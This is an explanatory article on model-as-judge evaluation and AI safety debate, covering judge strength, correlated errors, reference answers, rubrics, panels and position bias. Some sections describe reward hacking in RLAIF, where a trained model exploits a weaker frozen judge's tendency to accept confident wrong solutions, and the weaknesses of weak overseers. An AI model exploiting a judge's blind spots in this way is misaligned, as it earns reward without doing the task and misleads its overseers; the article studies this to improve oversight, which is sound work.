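# Judge Strength in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation and in AI Safety Debate

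## Two uses of a model as judge, and what judge strength means

A large language model (LLM) can act as a judge by reading a question and one or more answers, then giving a verdict on which answer is better or whether an answer is correct. Developers use these verdicts to rank and train models, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The model being judged is the evaluated model, and the difference in strength between it and the judge is the capability gap. The usual advice is to choose a judge at least as strong as the evaluated model.

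AI safety via debate, or safety debate, is a 2018 proposal for training AI systems whose answers people can't check on their own. It also ends in a judge's verdict, but the judge is deliberately weaker than the systems it judges. Two of those systems argue against each other, and their argument is meant to lead the judge to the right verdict anyway. Safety debate could not work if a good verdict always needed a judge as strong as the evaluated model. It therefore matters how much a verdict depends on the judge's ability, and what researchers mean by "ability" when they measure it.

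### A model in place of human raters

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the approach and includes the prompts used. The prompt opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and a list of qualities to weigh, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The version for comparing two answers also includes an instruction to ignore their order and length. The user's question and the answers follow, with markers showing where each answer starts and ends. The judge has to write a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

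The judge gives its verdict in one of three formats. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to either kind of prompt, and the judge checks the answers against it.

Comparing 6 models in pairs takes 15 pairings per question, and comparing 60 takes 1,770. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. A correct reference solution can make up for a judge's lack of strength, because the judge no longer has to work out the answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a 2026 test of models as physics markers, the models marked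 structured questions more accurately when the prompt contained a correct solution and less accurately when it contained a false one.

The rest of the wording seems to matter less. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared three levels of prompt detail for classifying answers as accurate or not, and overall accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8%. The longest prompt gained 4.5 points on the ambiguous cases, where accuracy was only in the sixties, but lost as many on the benchmark's "nearly agree" cases.

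The judge's situation depends more on how its verdict is used than on the format. Often the verdict just becomes a benchmark score. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from human-written puzzles, roughly half of each model's score rests on the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol regraded the same answers, no model's score moved by more than 1.6 points, so the benchmark kept the older judge. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning against expert-written rubrics, uses the small model o4-mini to grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It chose o4-mini because the model agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other and cost less to run. The standard advice allows for this. The practitioners' guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* recommends starting with the most capable judge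 and cutting costs later, once its verdicts match those of people.

The verdict can also become a training reward in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic's Constitutional AI is an early example. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a model picked the more harmless of two responses, and preference tuning then trained the evaluated model on that choice.

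*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that uses a judge's votes as a training reward. The experiment trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen, so it did not learn during the run. In the plain RLAIF version, the evaluated model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. Training then adjusts the evaluated model to increase this reward.

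When a judge scores a benchmark, the answers already exist, so a mistaken verdict only makes a score wrong. In training, the evaluated model learns from the mistake. If the judge tends to accept confident wrong solutions, training produces more of them. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. The trained model can also overtake the judge. In this experiment, it began slightly below the judge on the mathematics problems and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues think it natural for a developer to use its previous generation of model to judge the next one, which would routinely put weaker judges over stronger models, even without debate.

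### The debate game

Safety debate starts from a limit of human feedback. People can train a system by rating its behaviour only as long as they can tell good behaviour from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for the cases beyond that limit:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
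3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge here is a person, instructed to do something like reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The agents can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a user can ask a question and stop at step 2 without running the rest of the debate, because the agent has learned, if training went well, to give answers that would survive one.

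"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have picked Bali without considering the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska. The debate ends when an agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind with another statement. By then the judge has followed one line of argument to a point small enough to settle, without hearing every consideration about beaches, weather and price.

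The debate proposal depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They called its truth in any given setting an empirical matter. The proposal also assumes that the judge is weaker than the debaters, since a judge as capable as they are could evaluate their answers directly and would hardly need the debate. It is therefore only interesting if a weaker judge can still reach correct verdicts. Their argument from complexity theory, where a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions, implies that the judge must still exceed some threshold of performance, above which only the debaters' abilities limit the outcome. They left open whether people are above it.

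Later experiments mostly replace the human judge with a weaker model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They distinguished their work from LLM-as-a-judge because they were interested in how accurate a weak judge is, rather than in a judge as strong as the debaters.

| | LLM-as-a-judge | Safety debate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace human raters, for benchmark scores or for training rewards | Train honest systems on questions that people can't check unaided |
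| Strength of the judge | By usual advice, at least that of the evaluated model; in RLAIF the judge may fall behind | Below that of the debaters, by design |
| Incentives of the judged models | None on a benchmark; in RLAIF, to win the judge's approval by any means that works | To beat an opponent who gains by exposing errors |
| What counts as success | Verdicts match those of people, or known answers | The judge reaches correct verdicts it could not reach alone, and honesty is the winning strategy |

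### Solving, grading and general rank

To call a judge weak, one has to measure it against something, and researchers do this in three ways that don't always agree.

The simplest way to measure a judge's strength is to give it the questions and count how many it solves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge in the RLAIF experiment, solved about 66% of the mathematics problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report solve rates for both judges and debaters, and the difference between them is the capability gap. On the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, their judge Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% and the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.5%. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B as judge solved 65.2% and Qwen3.5-122B as debater 73.7%. Both pairs count as a weak judge with a stronger debater, but the gap is 50 points in the first and 8.5 in the second.

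The judge's main job is grading, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of this. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%, though it has shown no ability to grade. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of accepted answers that are correct and recall R is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The judge that accepts everything has a misleadingly high F1 of 0.89. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, which is 0.44 for the same judge. The 2026 RLAIF experiment uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, takes into account right and wrong verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers,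 and is 0 by convention for such a judge. A grading score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

A general ranking measures a judge's strength without regard to the task. The usual one comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The votes yield Elo ratings, as in chess, and a model rated 400 points below another should win about one vote in eleven. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to represent general capability and measured skill in the overseer's role separately. They model the relation between the two as a line with a flat stretch at each end. Extra general ability doesn't help below some minimum, where the model can't do the task at all, or above some maximum, where its skill can't improve further. In their debate game, judges with higher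 general ratings did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from models, while on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ the curve was mostly flat. They also suspect that Arena ratings partly reflect what people like to read.

A model can rank highly overall and be able to solve a problem, yet still grade answers to it wrongly. In a case study from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45. GPT-4, the top-scoring model in that study, gave the correct total of 280 dollars when asked directly. When it judged two wrong answers, 115 and 295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly (100, 90 and 90) but added them up to 295 and declared that answer accurate.

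This was not an isolated mistake. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then putting its solution into the prompt as a reference, reduced them to 3. Since GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, most of the 14 failures can't have come from a lack of mathematical ability, and the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

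Newer models also misjudge some of the problems they can solve, between 14% and 37% of them in *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Better solvers were still better judges on average, and all the models reached about 95% accuracy when the prompt contained the right answer. Lin and colleagues also found that better solvers judged better across whole datasets, but the link was weak on individual questions once they controlled for whether the evaluated answer was right. Solving ability is therefore a fair guide for choosing between two models as judge, but a poor guide to whether a particular verdict is correct.

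Solve rate can also understate how well a model judges. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60–74% of the problems reached 76–91% when they only had to check an answer. Part of that increase requires no skill, since a guess between "correct" and "incorrect" is often right. Still, a judge that looks weak by its solve rate may be a decent grader, which matters for the weak-judge premise.

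### Consultancy and information asymmetry

The standard comparison for testing whether debate helps a judge is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced under that name in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for one of two answers and has no opponent. The answer is assigned at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a system learns to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is.

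When the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who simply believes the consultant scores 50%, so consultancy is easy to beat. In open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and the same judge matches the consultant's accuracy, which was 88%, 84% or 71%, depending on the type of task, in the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues. They acknowledged that the assigned-role version is probably a weak baseline, and they also had the judge answer with no help, which is a harder test of whether debate adds anything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, where one judge reads a separate case for each answer. Neither side responds to the other, so any further gain from debate has to come from refutation.

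Consultancy also connects debate to ordinary RLAIF. Elasky and colleagues arrange the options in a sequence, with the same weak judge throughout. In the first, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, which is close to ordinary RLAIF. In open consultancy, the model that wrote the answer also defends it. A proposer-critic debate adds a critic that may agree or disagree.

The other device is information asymmetry, where the debaters can see something that the judge can't. It goes back to Irving and colleagues, who wanted to test debate in 2018, when few AI systems outperformed people at a task. They gave the debaters more information as a substitute for better reasoning, showing them an image and the judge only a few of its pixels. Michael and colleagues did the same with science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw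 only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software certified as genuine.

Hiding the text from the judge creates a clean information gap between judge and debaters, even when both are people of similar ability. But the debaters can help just by quoting the right passage, and the judge may need little skill to see what follows from it. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran reading tasks with a hidden article alongside mathematics, logic and knowledge questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see. On those questions, debaters can help only by reasoning better than the judge can alone.

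## Model judges working alone, checked against people and known answers

The case for trusting a model's verdict started with Zheng and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with human raters on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in subjects such as writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Six chatbots answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 human raters, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, slightly more often than two human raters agreed with each other (81%). These figures exclude ties, and a verdict that flipped when the two answers swapped places counted as a tie. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%.

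Many of these comparisons were easy to judge, because GPT-4 was itself the strongest of the six models compared and three of the others were open models with 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and almost always when one was far better. Weaker judges also did fairly well. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model matched people's choices 83% and 84% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4. But they gave clear verdicts less often, so their figures are based on about 1,500 votes each, compared with more than 1,900 for GPT-4.

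GPT-4 matched human raters well, but it also accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 mathematics gradings. A human rater and GPT-4 can agree on which answer is more helpful without either having checked the arithmetic.

### Who grades whom

Zheng and colleagues used the strongest model they had as the judge. Many later projects don't, often because of cost. PRBench has the small o4-mini grade GPT-5, and Puzzling-Bench kept Claude Opus 4.8 as its judge after newer models came out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), a study of what a judge needs to see, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then over a year old, for the experiments in which a judge's feedback goes back to the model. The study also started runs with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 but stopped them because of the price.

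In a software migration test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as having a model convert the files. One judge in that project changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. For its chatbot comparison, the project used a judge from the same model family as one of the competitors and listed this as a limitation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) drew all its judges and evaluated agents from two capability tiers of a single model family. Its "ground truth" was also partly circular, because human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code directories and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39.

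*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) is a clear case of an older judge grading newer models. Several models sat the written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. A human examining committee marked their papers, as did GPT-4o, which had the criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. The committee scored GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company as GPT-4o, 29 points above the Polish model Bielik. GPT-4o scored the best candidate only 5 points above Bielik, the worst. It gave inflated marks and missed many of the legal errors that the committee pointed out. The capability gap can't fully explain this, since GPT-4o was also too generous to the weakest candidate.

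Fixed judges do fall behind the models they grade, although a handful of cases can't show how often. Few projects seem to correct for this. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as averaging over several prompts.

### A judge that only compares answers

The effect of a capability gap is easiest to see with a judge that marks an answer correct only if it matches its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how such a judge affects scores, which depends on how often two models make the same mistake. The paper measured that first, mainly with data from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong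 option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

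Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, marking all the other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A simplified example shows where both errors come from. Suppose the judge answers 80 of a test's 100 questions correctly. Suppose also that a stronger model gets right every question that a weaker one does, and that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

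Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judge also gets those 50 right, so it marks them correct. On another 30, the judge is right and the model is wrong, so the judge marks the model's answers wrong. Both are wrong on the last 20, but on 12 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks correct. The model therefore scores 62, although it got only 50 right.

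A model that gets 90 questions right would score 86. It earns 80 points where the judge is also right. On 10 other questions, the judge is wrong and rejects the model's correct answers. On the last 10, both are wrong, but the model earns 6 points for matching the judge's mistakes.

| Questions the model gets right | Right answers marked correct | Shared mistakes marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
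| 50 | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| 70 | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| 80 | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Once a model becomes more accurate than the judge, further improvement lowers its score. A perfect model scores 80, the same as a model that answers only 68 questions correctly. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, because a weaker model sometimes answers correctly where the judge would be wrong, and loses credit for it. But this kind of judge can't reward a correct answer it doesn't have itself, however good the evaluated model becomes.

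### Judges that read the answer

Most judges read the working as well as the final answer, and working can be easier to check than to produce. One MT-Bench question asks for a value of x that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal to zero. A judge that can't solve a cubic equation can still put in x = 2, get 32 − 18 − 14 = 0 and accept the answer. On the 10 questions in the example where the stronger model was right and the judge wrong, a judge that reads the working could recover some of the lost points. Elasky and colleagues found that models check answers more accurately than they solve problems.

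Lin and colleagues' results offer a rough test of whether judges do more than compare each answer with their own. They split each judge's gradings according to whether the judge had solved the question itself. On questions it had got wrong, a judge that only compared answers would never accept a correct one, so its F1 score would be 0. Their eleven judges, which read each answer, scored between 33% and 55% on such questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. Leniency could account for much of that, however, because a judge that accepts everything also gets some credit. Across the datasets, the share of answers that each judge marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, scored highest on questions it had got wrong, probably because many of them were easy for other models.

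Large models could also be lenient judges. Mistral Large 2, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were the three most lenient, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had solved but the evaluated model got wrong, even Llama 3.1 405B graded only about 60% of answers correctly. This helps explain why solving a question correlated only weakly with grading an answer to it correctly. Lin and colleagues measured a correlation below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and above 0.5 in none.

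Researchers disagree about whether a model must be good at a task to judge it well. Some argue that comparing answers is easier than writing them, so a judge can be useful on tasks it does badly itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that this does not hold in general, because a model's performance on a task may still affect whether its verdicts measure the right thing. *Variation in Verification* (2025) partly supports both views. Better solvers were generally better judges, but the relation was linear only for problems of medium difficulty. Judges recognised correct answers more reliably as problems got easier, while their ability to catch wrong answers followed no clear pattern with difficulty. Mistakes were harder to catch when stronger models had made them, so a capability gap between the judge and the model it judges directly weakens error detection.

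Judges also have difficulty with mistakes that resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 9 judges on 39 models, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The judges saw only the free-text answers, without the correct answers for reference, and marked each one right or wrong. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

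They measured similarity as κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). c_obs is how often two models choose the same option, allowing for the probability each model gives to each option, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, then by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42.

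Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is harmless, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple choice (51% to 41%). Part of the remaining correlation could arise because free-text accuracy may differ from multiple-choice accuracy. Excluding only the judge itself from a leaderboard would not remove this bias.

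Goel and colleagues also found that stronger judges' scores followed accuracy more closely. With similarity held constant, the coefficient linking a model's accuracy to its score was 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B as judge, 0.86 for the 32B version and 1.04 for the 72B version. However, different models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable, so a stronger judge will probably share more errors with the strong models it grades. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model learning from a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two were less alike.

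A developer can try to correct for a judge's bias with a small set of human labels. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 65% of a model's answers overall, the model's true accuracy a satisfies 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.65, which gives a = 60%. *Boundedly Bad Judges* uses these two acceptance rates to estimate a model's quality. The rates must hold for the model being tested. If a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, the judge will accept more than 20% of them, and a correction that uses the old rates will overrate the new model.

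*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In experiments, the reduction was less than half. This limit applies to the newest models, for which a reliable, cheap judge would be most useful.

### Reference answers as a substitute for strength

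In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had failed to answer a question could still judge answers to it accurately when given a correct reference.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study, had 54 models and three human experts score 1,994 answers against known correct ones. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The experts' average agreement with each other was 0.80. The mid-size open models Mixtral 8x22B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B reached 0.81 with the experts, slightly more than GPT-4.1 (0.79) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.77). GPT-5-chat ranked 33rd by correlation with the human scores, behind the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. Mixtral had written some of the answers, which may have helped it a little, but that can't explain the results for Gemma and Llama 3. When the prompt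 included a reference answer, a model's general ranking was a poor guide to how well it judged.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judged 64,824 solutions from Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the correct answer in the prompt. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time when it could write only ten tokens, or a few words. Qwen3-4B reached 87.81% when allowed to reason at length, so a model with 4 billion parameters could usefully grade one with 32 billion.

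A judge could have come close to the 89.55% by accepting every solution to the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. It would have been right about 89% of the time, because Qwen2.5-32B solved 95.45% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.49%. Some judges that did well at mathematics did poorly elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics but 58.7% on general reasoning, and even the best judges scored only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

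SLMJury's subtitle is about whether small models can judge as well as large ones, but Laddha and colleagues ran no large judge on these right-or-wrong questions. They compared the two directly only on MT-Bench, where judges rate conversations from 1 to 5 and there is usually no single correct answer. Phi-4's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of two large models, and the best small judge reached 0.57. The small judges did badly in this comparison, though agreeing with large models isn't the same as being right.

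Size mattered more in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), where most tasks had no reference answer. Judges had to decide, for example, whether a reply was harmful or a jailbreak had worked. Only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, Qwen2.5 7B, passed the first round of grading, even though small models faced a lower bar. GPT-4o and several open models with 32 billion parameters or more agreed closely with the human labels. The evidence is thin, with 534 items and a single human annotator, and the tasks differ from SLMJury's. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a judge can be weaker when it has a reference answer.

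Judges can also make mistakes when they have a reference answer. The Polish exam judge had the correct legal analysis and still inflated the marks. Comparing a long legal argument with a model answer takes more judgment than checking whether a number matches. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to questions about legislation agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It was too strict in 10.8% of cases, because it tended to reject answers that were right but underspecified, and too lenient in 0.9%.

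A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the references with different answers and found that judges often followed their own knowledge instead. A reference may therefore help least where the judge is confident in a false belief, which is where a weak judge needs it most. The test is artificial, though, and ignoring a false reference might seem sensible.

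When no outside reference exists, a judge can write its own. Lin and colleagues had each judge solve the question first, then grade with its own solution as the reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved grading for judges that solved more than half the questions themselves and made it worse for judges below that level. A self-written reference can stop a capable judge from being misled by the answer it is grading. But Lin and colleagues warn that a judge with a wrong reference might penalise a correct answer for disagreeing with it.

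### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer must contain. Expert-written rubrics can break a hard judgment into many small checks, which let PRBench use a cheap judge on professional work. A judge can also write its own rubric, and Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes verdicts more consistent in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They generated six answers to each of 650 questions, had a judge compare every pair in both orders, and counted how often its two verdicts on a pair disagreed. When all six answers came from the same model and were close in quality, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs. GPT-5-Chat did so on 44%, more often than Qwen3-4B (39%).

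Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their standards from one pair to the next. They had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced the contradictions by 16.1%. Judges that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on questions with known preferences (rank correlation 0.89 across 13 judges), though a consistent judge can still be wrong. People were also inconsistent, at a rate of 33% on the harder pairs. That figure is not quite comparable with the models' because different people saw the two orders, so it also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

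A self-written rubric has the same limit as a self-written reference, because a judge that doesn't know what a good proof needs won't put it in the rubric. Even an expert's rubric depends on how the judge interprets it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites research in which models often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

### Panels

Several weak judges could in principle replace one strong judge. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold for models that share errors.

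Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put numbers on the loss. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and a majority of 100 human annotators set the correct label. For each pair of judges, Kohli computed φ, the correlation between their errors, and then used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

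n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation φ̄ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

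The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, against 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Human annotators showed medium or high disagreement on two-thirds of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on RewardBench, a test of which of two responses is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss with ten open models, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

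Combining small judges also added little accuracy. The best three-judge panel in SLMJury scored 89.61%, 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone. But Feng and colleagues found that panels usually became more consistent than their best member, with gains of 2–7% for a panel of strong models and 2–15% for a panel of weaker ones. Panels may therefore reduce random variation in verdicts without correcting the mistakes their members share.

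Letting the judges discuss their verdicts mostly made the results worse. In SLMJury, three judges criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every version of the discussion scored below its strongest member judging alone, the best by 0.77 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict gives the others little to examine, so a confident wrong judge can persuade one that was right. Feng and colleagues had judges discuss answers in assigned roles such as critic and scientist. Contradictions rose from 39% to 65% of difficult pairs for Qwen3-4B, but fell from 65% to 52% for the larger Qwen3-30B. Both experiments are sometimes called debate, but their judges confer as equals, whereas the debaters in safety debate argue against each other.

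## Swap tests for position bias

When a judge compares two answers, their order sometimes decides the verdict. Researchers can measure this tendency, called position bias, without knowing which answer is better. In a swap test, they show the judge the same two answers twice, once in each order, and count the verdicts that change.

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict is the same in both orders. First-position bias is the share on which the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and second-position bias is the share on which it picks whichever comes second.

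Suppose two equally good models, X and Y, each answer the same 100 questions. On 60 questions, the judge picks the same model whichever answer comes first, choosing each model 30 times. On another 30 it always picks the first answer, and on the last 10 it always picks the second. If X's answer always comes first, X wins 30 of the consistent verdicts plus the 30 that go to the first answer, so it beats Y 60 to 40 only because of the order. If the order is reversed, X loses 60 to 40.

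Coming first therefore changes a model's win rate by half the difference between the two biases, which is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points here. If the judge had picked the first answer on 20 questions and the second on 20, it would have been just as inconsistent, but neither model would have gained from its position.

### Results since 2023

Zheng and colleagues made the test harder by having GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 MT-Bench questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. All three favoured the first answer. Claude's preference was partly for the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%, but it then leaned towards the second answer.

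Those models are long out of date, but some newer ones still show position bias. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran three recent judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries. The last column of the table shows the half-difference rule applied to both sets of results.

| Judge | Test | Always picks the first answer | Always picks the second answer | Effect of coming first on a model's win rate |
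|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zheng and colleagues | 30% | 5% | +12.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Zheng and colleagues | 50% | 1% | +24 points |
| Claude-v1 | Zheng and colleagues | 75% | 0% | +37.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 4% | 7% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 27% | −12 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% | 79% | −40 points |

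When shown each pair in both orders, Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one pair. Human raters declared a tie in only 15% of their judgments, so the summaries weren't all alike. The prompt asked for a single letter with no reasoning, which may have made the bias worse.

The same model can show very different position bias on another task. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen judges on short factual answers and found almost no position bias in Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second answer in both studies, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that it leaned towards the first on 21 of 29 questions. That result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the order as random yet treats answer A as the one that came first, so some of the lean could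 be a real preference for those answers.

Identical answers are too easy a test of position bias, because a judge can detect that they match and declare a tie. The 2023 judges did this every time, though they were badly biased on answers that were merely similar. This weakens the evidence from *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which seems to contradict the findings above. It tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on pairs of identical answers and called their position bias negligible, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always picking the first answer.

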